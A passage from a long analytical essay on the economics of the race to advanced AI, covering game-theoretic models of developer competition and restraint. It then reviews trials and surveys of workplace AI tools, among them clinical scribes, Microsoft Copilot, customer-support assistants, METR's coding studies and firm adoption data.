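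In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, so a limit on chips, for example, would delay it. With few firms, the limit would also raise the chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives, because developers would have less room to work on safety alongside capability. Above the critical number of firms, the limit would lower that chance.

Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly argues for favouring a single developer, because a large enough subsidy would let that developer both win the race and be very safe. Either policy would conflict with the usual aims of competition law, and the subsidy would help only if the government chose a developer that wanted to be careful.

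### What one developer's restraint does to its rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from a credible commitment to go slower and invest more in safety. Its competitors have less reason to fear losing, so they slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because the firm would otherwise be tempted to speed up once its rivals slowed down.

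Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three developers moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Reaching the second level early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all.

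When all three developers race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, take 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates. A shared rule that maximized the developers' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

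The gap arises from how much safety a developer demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard H, which adds up the risk over time and gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). (The e here is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) A racing developer accepts another month only if it lowers H by at least

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers. The first r is the ordinary cost of waiting for money, 0.25 per cent a month. The next term, another 0.5 per cent, is there because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The last term is the pull of the prize. It depends on how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds (κ, kappa) and on the prize's share of everything at stake (π), and it comes to 7.5 per cent. A racing developer thus demands a reduction of about 0.083 in H for a month's delay. Under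 a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

If one developer in this model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two, still free to choose, reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

When one developer slows down, its rivals don't always slow down too. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down. But in a field of several developers, an extra month's lead also becomes more valuable to it, which gives it a reason to speed up. For small amounts of restraint among N developers, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. This is always true with two developers.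 With three, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. A modest public slowdown is therefore more likely to lead rivals to slow down in a two-company race than in a crowded one.

Gan also describes a way to slow all developers without a rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would all slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

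### Whether speed serves the racer

Grace doubts that racing is wise even for a selfish developer. She begins with an arms race between two sides, in which a side loses 1 by building weapons and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. She then adds a chance that building by either side destroys everything, in which case both sides lose 10. If neither side builds, both get 0. The other results for one side are as follows.

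| Chance of catastrophe | Builds alone | Holds back while the other builds | Both build | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −10 | −1 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −10 | −6 | Do what the other side does |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | Never build |

With these payoffs, "always build" stops being the best policy at a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe, and "never build" becomes the best at 90 per cent. Grace acknowledges making up the numbers.

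*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally answers her argument. Because a catastrophe would hit every racer, its probability appears on both sides of each racer's calculation and cancels out, so even a large risk deters no one. In the middle row of Grace's table, for example, the other side is building, and catastrophe is equally likely whether or not this side joins in. Joining affects only who wins if the world survives, so this side builds and expects to lose 6 instead of 10.

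This answer is sound if a rival is certain to build, if joining adds no danger, and if losing is terrible. The last condition is doubtful for a company. In Grace's game, losing to the other side is as bad as extinction. If that loss were less than 2 instead of 10, then at a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe a side would do better to hold back even while the other was building. Losing a market is surely much less bad than the end of the world, so commercial rivalry alone gives a company that believes in the danger a rather weak reason to join.

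People who favour racing usually have larger stakes in mind. Grace says friends have told her that the other side may have worse values, or may permanently impose a foolish version of them. They argue that racing is worth it even if survival is unlikely, because so much would depend on who had won if people did survive. She replies that almost anyone with such power might do similarly well, and that a developer's safety work could also help its rivals build safe AI.

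She tests the second reply with another model. Unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. The rival does no safety work, and would spoil the future 5 per cent of the time even with safe AI. A developer that puts everything into safety gives up its even chance of winning, but the rival benefits from half of its safety work. Grace finds that full safety is still the best choice. It halves a 14 per cent chance of a bad outcome, a reduction of about 7 percentage points, while letting the rival win for certain adds about 2.5 points of risk. The result depends on the rival using the safety work. If the rival ignored all of it, the careful developer would lose the race without making anyone safer.

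*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different case for racing. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason not to cheat, because they would lose cooperation later. But a developer far enough ahead could end the contest for good and would no longer need that cooperation. The post concludes that a developer that cannot rule out secret cheating should never pause. A commenter objects that a cheater who builds AI it cannot control also loses. The post's author concedes that the prize for winning may be uncertain, but doubts that anyone could tell when it had become safe to claim. That concession weakens the case considerably, because pausing looked so reckless only because the prize was so large.

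### Which game developers are playing

Grace (2026) returned to the subject in April with *AI as a Trojan horse race*, which compares AI developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each determined to finish before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't show that a city gains by having its horse inside first. Similarly, the fact that many companies are building AI quickly is poor evidence that doing so is in their interest, because they may have misjudged the game they are playing.

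These models are good for identifying the conditions that matter, such as the number of racers, the value of being first and how much danger each racer adds. They can't show which game developers are actually playing, because the modeller chooses the payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organization RAND, uses one game, and Grace's middle row describes another. According to Gan, a 2026 model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh covers both possibilities, with two firms racing for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

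Even with first-mover advantages, competition does not always make firms rush. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy a risky AI system. Some firms, trying to get ahead of their rivals, release it too early. Others wait to learn from their rivals' experiments for free, and then too few firms enter the market.

Gan calibrates his model by assuming that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then working out how strongly the prize must reward a lead for that to be their best choice. His figures describe what would follow from such a race, but they cannot be evidence that developers are in one. The model also omits the money people pay to be rid of toil, since developers in it earn nothing from serving customers, even though customers use all the computing power that research doesn't. Including that money could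 slow the race, because chips moved from research to serving customers could earn revenue immediately, or speed it up, because customers tend to prefer the more capable product.

### If one developer stops, will others do the work?

People at frontier developers sometimes defend their work by saying that others would do it if they stopped. The argument has some force, because if a developer closed, its customers would still want their meetings written up and their complaints answered, and would pay its rivals instead. But the closure would make no difference only if the rivals reached each new capability just as soon without that developer.

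Suppose the leading developer is 12 months from some capability, and its nearest rival is four months behind and working at the same speed. If the leader stops and the rival continues at that speed, the capability arrives in 16 months instead of 12.

But the rival may have been learning from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff and studying its products. If a quarter of the rival's speed came from this, it would now need more than 21 months, and the leader's exit would cause a delay of over nine months. Alternatively, the leader's researchers, chips and customers might all go to the rival. If they made it a quarter faster, it would need just under 13 months, and the exit would cause almost no delay.

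In Gan's model, most of the benefit of one developer's restraint comes from the danger it no longer creates itself, because the model treats each developer as a separate source of danger. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 per cent even if rivals didn't respond, and their slowing down lowers it by only another four points. If the danger instead comes mainly from whichever developer arrives first, the benefit would be much smaller, since another developer would soon take the leader's place.

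The argument that one company's withdrawal would do little to slow progress is most convincing for a company in third or fourth place, because its absence might barely affect the leader. For the leader, the argument depends on how long its lead is and how much the others copy from it. Amodei's remark that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that the direct delay from the leader's withdrawal would be short. How much the companies learn from one another is harder to establish, because a company's accounts don't show which of its ideas came from a competitor.

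## Experiments on how much work the tools remove

In models of firms that buy automation, a tool's saving is an assumption. Researchers can measure it with a randomized trial, in which they assign the tool at random, so the groups should differ only in whether they have the tool and in luck. People who volunteer to try new software may have been faster workers to begin with. Researchers usually report the result with a 95 per cent interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the tool may have made no difference.

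AI tools improve faster than researchers can test them. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR, 2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, noted in May that, apart from two of its own, most relevant experiments on technical workers dated from 2024 or earlier. Most published results therefore describe products that their sellers have since improved or replaced.

### Doctors' notes

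Ambient scribes are tools that write notes from a recording of a patient's visit. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (NEJM AI, 2025) reports a trial of two scribes with 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months from November 2024, a third of the doctors had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had Nabla, and a third worked as before. The researchers measured how long doctors spent writing notes and surveyed them about workload and burnout. The table compares doctors who had a scribe with those who didn't, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

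| | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) |

Nabla's users spent about a tenth less time on their notes, which Nabla (2025) publicized as an efficiency gain. DAX did not measurably shorten note-writing, yet its users reported at least as much relief, and doctors judged that the two products performed about equally well. Correcting a draft might be less tiring than typing a note, even if it takes as long, or doctors might like looking at the patient instead of the keyboard. Another possible explanation is that the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and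 people who receive a tool they hoped for may answer a questionnaire more favorably. The researchers want larger trials to confirm the results on burnout.

Doctors who had a scribe used it in only about a third of their visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it cut the time for each of those notes by about 32 per cent. Doctors might save less per note if they used it in every visit, since they presumably chose the visits where it would help most. They also occasionally found clinically significant errors in the drafts.

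A trial at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system, also appeared in NEJM AI in 2025 and found that AI scribes saved practitioners time and left them less exhausted by their work. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarizes medical research, 66 practitioners were randomly assigned to three six-week waves. Everyone eventually got a scribe, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a saving of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. Practitioners' sense of professional fulfilment rose too little to rule out chance.

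Twenty-two minutes a day comes to about 80 hours over a working year of 220 days. The hospital earns nothing from those hours if the doctor goes home earlier, but it may gain in other ways. In the Wisconsin trial, notes drafted by the scribe had more accurate diagnostic codes for billing, which could affect a hospital's income even if the scribe saved no time. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says that UCLA's trial covered one medical centre for a short time, and calls for longer studies of the cost and quality of care.

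### Email and meetings

Microsoft ran a much larger trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to its email, meeting and writing programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 firms during the tool's early rollout. A random selection of these workers had access during the six-month experiment. In the last three months, 80 per cent of those with access used Copilot. These users spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside their regular hours.

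Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports a saving of about 1.4 hours a week, or 12 per cent, for everyone who had access, whether or not they used it. This figure is more useful to an employer who plans to buy licences for the whole staff.

An earlier version of the paper gave a larger saving, 3.6 hours, mostly because it counted only regular users. The trial directly measures the average effect of having access to the tool, which in that version was a saving of 1.3 hours, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.7. To estimate the effect of using the tool, the researchers assume that access saved non-users nothing and attribute the whole saving to users. If about 36 per cent of workers count as users, an average of 1.3 hours becomes 3.6 hours per user. If 80 per cent do, an average of 1.4 hours becomes a little under two.

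Copilot did not reduce the time people spent in meetings. In the earlier version, workers averaged 5.2 hours a week in online meetings before the trial, and access to Copilot added about five minutes, with an interval from almost zero to ten minutes. Yet people used Copilot more often in the meeting program than in any other. It may have spared them from taking notes or listening closely without letting them leave any sooner.

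One explanation is that a worker can change how she handles her own inbox but cannot shorten a meeting without her colleagues' agreement, and few of them had Copilot. Even in the teams with the most access, an average of only 37 per cent of close co-workers had it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, reports that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. The effect could differ at a company where everyone has the tool and managers reorganize work around it, but a trial that gives it to scattered individuals can't measure that.

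The workers answered about as many emails as before, and the researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work they did. Much of the saved time seems to have gone into longer uninterrupted stretches and less work in the evenings. Two hours is about 5 per cent of a 40-hour week, so this is a real benefit to the workers, but an employer that looked only at the number of documents finished would not have noticed it.

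Laboratory trials had suggested larger gains. Microsoft (2024) gave 147 freelancers a set of office tasks, and those with Copilot finished them 29 per cent faster. They were 63 per cent faster at creating content and 19 per cent faster at summarizing a meeting. In the field experiment, the saving on documents was much smaller, and the researchers could not rule out zero saving for documents as a whole. Laboratory participants complete their tasks entirely on screen, but an office document may wait days for a colleague's comments, and a faster first draft does little to shorten that wait.

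### Customer support

Support agents handle many short, similar requests, so researchers can count their output more easily than an office worker's. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered questions about business software by chat. An assistant built on a GPT-3 family model suggested replies, which agents could send, change or ignore. The company introduced it in stages from late 2020, so the tool is very old by the field's standards.

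Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average, so resolving the same number would take about 13 per cent fewer hours. The gain for the least experienced and least skilled agents was about 30 per cent. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies tended to work, so it could pass on to newcomers what good agents already knew.

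The company decided which agents received the assistant first, so this study was not a randomized trial. The researchers compared each agent's results before and after receiving the assistant, and used agents who were still waiting for it to estimate what would have happened without it. This method works as long as managers did not give the assistant first to teams that were already about to improve.

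A company that constantly trains new agents has more reason to buy the assistant than one with a stable, experienced staff, because it gains much more from the tool. The average gain across all agents can mislead both companies about how much they would benefit.

### Programmers who were slower than they thought

In 2023, GitHub's researchers reported a trial in which 95 developers were asked to build a simple web server. Those using Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, finished about 56 per cent faster, with a confidence interval of 21 to 89 per cent. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, found that its sources repeated this figure more often than any other productivity number, although it came from a single two-hour exercise. A later trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports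 that the average gain in that trial was 26 per cent, mostly for junior developers, with little or no gain for senior developers who knew their code.

METR's 2025 trial studied the people who, on that evidence, were least likely to benefit. It recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained established open-source software. They brought 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that studies that let developers bring their own work are more realistic but tend to be small. The developers mainly used the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were good tools for early 2025.

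The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with an interval of 2 to 39 per cent. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), they had forecast that AI would make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. On a task that takes an hour by hand, the average developer would have expected to spend about 46 minutes with AI, spent 71, and believed afterwards that AI had saved 12 minutes. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* attributes the slowdown to time spent steering the AI, waiting for it and correcting its mistakes.

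The result is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, and it is now out of date even for experts. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can carry out longer programming tasks on their own. The follow-up included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Interval |
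|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates show a time saving, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, and by more than these estimates, because the trial was losing the developers and tasks that had the most to gain from AI.

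To take part, developers had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number were unwilling. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

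Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves nothing on six of them and halves the time on the other four, so her true saving is 20 per cent. If she withholds two of those four from the study, the measured saving on the remaining eight is 12.5 per cent. The estimate falls further if other developers with large savings don't take part.

An independent reanalysis supports this account of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a time saving of 6 per cent across the whole sample, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can roughly predict where AI will help, holding those tasks back lowers the average measured saving. They seem better at ranking tasks by how much AI will help than at estimating the size of the saving.

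METR collected data from 57 developers when it tried to repeat its experiment, so The Next Web overstated the problem when it wrote that METR could not repeat it because developers refused to work without AI. METR thinks these refusals affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept some people away regardless of their feelings about AI. METR still considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster developers have become.

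The refusals are stronger evidence of demand than high survey scores would be, because a developer who turned down the study gave up $50 an hour for work on tasks she could choose herself. One of the original developers hesitated to come back because "I really like using AI!", and another participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But a refusal doesn't prove that AI saved the developer time. The developers in the 2025 trial might well have refused too, since they believed the tools made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

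### Felt and measured savings

People have trouble judging how much time a tool saves them because they don't see how long the same task would have taken without it. Agents make this harder. Some developers in a METR study worked on something else while an agent ran, and afterwards had trouble saying how long either task had taken.

People don't always overestimate how much the tools help them. In the GitHub trial, developers estimated their own gain at about 35 per cent on average, below the measured 56 per cent, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include their estimate. Developers in that trial did a short, self-contained exercise, whereas METR's worked on large projects, where code that looks right can cause problems later. Two cases are too few to establish when people overestimate, but they are reason enough not to rely on self-reported gains, which may be too high or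 too low.

Doctors may also misjudge how much time they save. According to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*, hospital executives and researchers responded to the UCLA trial by pointing to clinicians who say scribes save them more than an hour a day. Some may be right, since an average can hide large individual savings. But a doctor who finishes the day less tired could also easily assume she saved a lot of time.

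In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times faster, but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Both could be true, because people can use AI for tasks they wouldn't have thought worth doing by hand. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an afternoon instead of two weeks. A measure of speed counts all the time saved, even if she would have lost very little by going without the display.

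There are also reasons to discount the survey's largest numbers. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

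Tools can also save time without reducing mental load. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey of technical staff who used coding agents, 31 per cent reported a higher mental load and 51 per cent a lower one. The change in mental load was barely correlated with the hours they thought they had saved (0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). One respondent said, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". The reported hours also left out time spent on material that colleagues had produced with AI, so some of the time one worker saved may have become extra work for another.

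A manager who asks staff whether they like a tool will therefore learn more about how much relief it gives them than about how much time it saves. A hospital worried about exhausted doctors quitting may reasonably pay for DAX even if notes take as long as before, but one that plans to schedule more patients because its doctors like the tool could be badly disappointed. The developer receives the same fee in both cases. Trials of individual workers don't show whether firms as a whole earn a return on this spending, which has to be judged from the firms' accounts.

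The value workers place on AI tools is a poor guide to what employers will pay for them. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay, and some people named sums larger than their estimated salary. Workers also don't receive most of the value of their work. A programmer on a fixed salary might pay a good deal to avoid a dull afternoon, while her employer would care mainly about what she got done.

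None of these trials follows anyone for more than about six months. That is too short to show whether new support agents who rely on suggested replies eventually become experts, or whether an employer leaves vacancies unfilled once the staff work faster. Longer trials would have to withhold the tool from some people, which gets harder and more expensive as the tools improve and fewer people agree to work without them.

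The trials mostly compare having a tool with having none, but sales of the next model depend on how much better it is than the current one. A hospital that already saves 22 minutes a day with a scribe would gain only three more from one that saves 25, and its doctors might not notice the difference. In programming, the improvement from one generation of tools to the next may be much larger. The closest evidence here comes from the ten developers who took part in both of METR's studies. AI slowed down the group they belonged to in early 2025, and later tools probably made the ten faster. But they had also had more practice by then, and they chose which tasks to submit. No one asked their employers how much more they would pay for the newer model.

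## What workplace records and surveys show about adoption and returns

When a tool saves time, an employer can ask for more output, cut payroll or lighten the workload. The trials ended too soon to show which of these employers choose. Payroll records, software logs and surveys cover longer periods, but they lack random assignment, so the firms and workers who adopted the tools may have been different to begin with.

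### Where the saved time goes

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to the country's payroll records. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, including office clerks, teachers, customer-support staff and software developers. By late 2024, about 43 per cent of employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots and only 6 per cent forbade it. Where an employer encouraged use, bought a company version and offered training, 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

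Humlum and Vestergaard found that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, pay and hours changed no differently for chatbot users than for similar people who didn't use chatbots. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent by December 2024. They compared changes in pay because users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than non-users, and had already earned that much more before ChatGPT. Total hours also did not fall at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

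In Microsoft's trial, access to Copilot saved workers an average of about 3.5 per cent of a 40-hour week. If Danish employers had cut their payrolls by that much, the cut should have been visible in the records. Instead, 85 per cent of the chatbot users put saved time into other tasks, about 30 per cent spent longer on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure.

In several of these occupations, the share of early-career workers fell, as it has in the United States. The overall drop was about 0.6 percentage points in two years, but employers' adoption of chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of it. An employer might also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work later, and a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss that.

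These records can't show whether employers made more money from the extra tasks, because the company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022. Their results also concern the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, whereas later agents can do much longer tasks.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company set no limit on their use of the tools. It measured output in pull requests, each a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it goes into the product.

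The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI probably wasn't responsible for the whole increase, because output also rose for other reasons. He and colleagues estimated a gain of 46 per cent from AI by comparing developers with coworkers in the same month whose use of AI had not changed. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was clearly more than chance. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

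A target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features increased slightly faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure what the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by about 70 per cent over the same months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even so, $856 is less than 6 per cent of the cost of a developer if the company pays $15,000 a month for one. The lowest estimate of the gain would cover the spending on the tool if the extra pull requests were as valuable as the old ones and cost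 nothing to check.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so the number without human review rose from about 11 to 99 on the same scale. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

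The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality did not drop suddenly. But faults that make code harder to maintain can take years to matter, and He and colleagues did not measure them. Some of the labour the company saved may turn out to have been necessary checking.

The gain also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022. In older projects the estimate was 12 per cent, but the true effect could have been zero. A bank with thirty-year-old software would probably gain less than this company did, especially as few banks would give their staff an unlimited budget.

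### From code to software that people use

Reviewing is one of several stages between writing code and selling a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of a gain remains after each stage. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people who might have been using AI privately.

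The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version a developer publishes for people to use. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The last column adds the effects of agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and both kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +1,630% |
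| Files changed | +51% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +30% |

The totals in the last column are rough because Demirer and colleagues add up effects estimated on different groups of developers. People may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who took up Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23 per cent more commits in the same period. That is too little to account for the increase in commits, and it wouldn't explain why the gain shrinks so much by release.

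Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a formula for each stage. Output y depends on the material x that arrives from the stage before and on human effort h, both of which equal 1 before the tool arrives:

y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25h⁻³)^(−1/3)

In a simplified formula, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 43 per cent if people put in the same effort as before. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 59 per cent, because somebody still has to test the code and decide what to do with it. The formula predicts that the 228 per cent increase in lines of code with autocomplete leads, after five stages, to 9 per cent more releases, close to the measured 10 per cent. Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's numbers to fit the autocomplete results. Agents did better than it predicts at several stages, probably because they can take on some of the later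 work themselves.

An app has to attract users to earn money. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, estimated from the number of ratings, did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. The new apps may be worse than the old ones, or users may not have found them yet.

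Demirer and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the additional apps reach hardly anyone. But if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, a third more apps would still reach that modest audience. App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves, so counts of apps and downloads miss the purchases that companies avoid by building their own. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI.

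### When the tools add work

A bottleneck later in the process usually means more work for the people who handle that stage. At the company that set a target of doubling output, 11 per cent of developers' activity was timestamped outside normal hours, up from 7 per cent. Such a target would probably make people work harder even without AI, so the increase isn't a clean measure of the tools' effect. In Microsoft's trial, which had no such target, Copilot users worked less outside their regular hours.

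Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether chatbots had brought them new work. Among users whose employers had done nothing to promote the tools, 12 per cent said yes. Some were doing more of their existing tasks, and others had taken on tasks that did not exist before. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that the use of AI followed the rules. Chatbots also created work for people who did not use them. Ten per cent of teachers who were non-users reported new duties, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

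The evidence on strain is self-reported. In McKinsey's survey, 47 per cent of middle managers and ordinary staff who used AI reported at least one bad effect, such as mental fatigue, pressure to take on more work or too much AI output. Among executives and senior managers, the figure was 31 per cent. The people who approve AI purchases thus seem to feel less of the strain, which may be one reason it doesn't deter them from buying.

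### How many firms buy, and what they gain

The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms every two weeks. Between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Poleg's chart of the survey results in *AI adoption by firm size* shows that by 9 August, use ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, puts the share at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is higher because large firms, which use AI more, employ so many people.

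Older Census figures are not comparable with newer ones, because the Bureau changed its question in late 2025. It used to ask about AI in production, and now asks about AI in any business function. A plumbing firm that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could have answered no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, measured with the old question, grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Growth since then looks slower, with the share rising from about 18 per cent at the end of 2025 to just over 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

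Workers are ahead of their employers in adopting AI. Allen cites a separate survey in which 41 per cent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them were presumably using tools their firms had never bought, as many Danish workers did.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. In this McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI. The sample leans towards large companies, with more than a third of respondents working for one with revenue above $1 billion, and McKinsey does not claim that it represents American workers generally. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in AI adoption because it sells advice on how to use AI.

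In McKinsey's survey, 37 per cent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Some of the others may not know whether AI contributed, since few companies keep separate accounts for it. About 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and called its value significant. Yet 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive, and 60 per cent expected their organisation to spend more on it in the coming year.

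A low figure for returns on AI suits McKinsey, a consultancy that offers to raise them, though it would embarrass a seller of AI tools. Tinkoff and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the most successful organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. The successful group had only 92 respondents, and companies that were doing well anyway may have had more money to spend on redesign.

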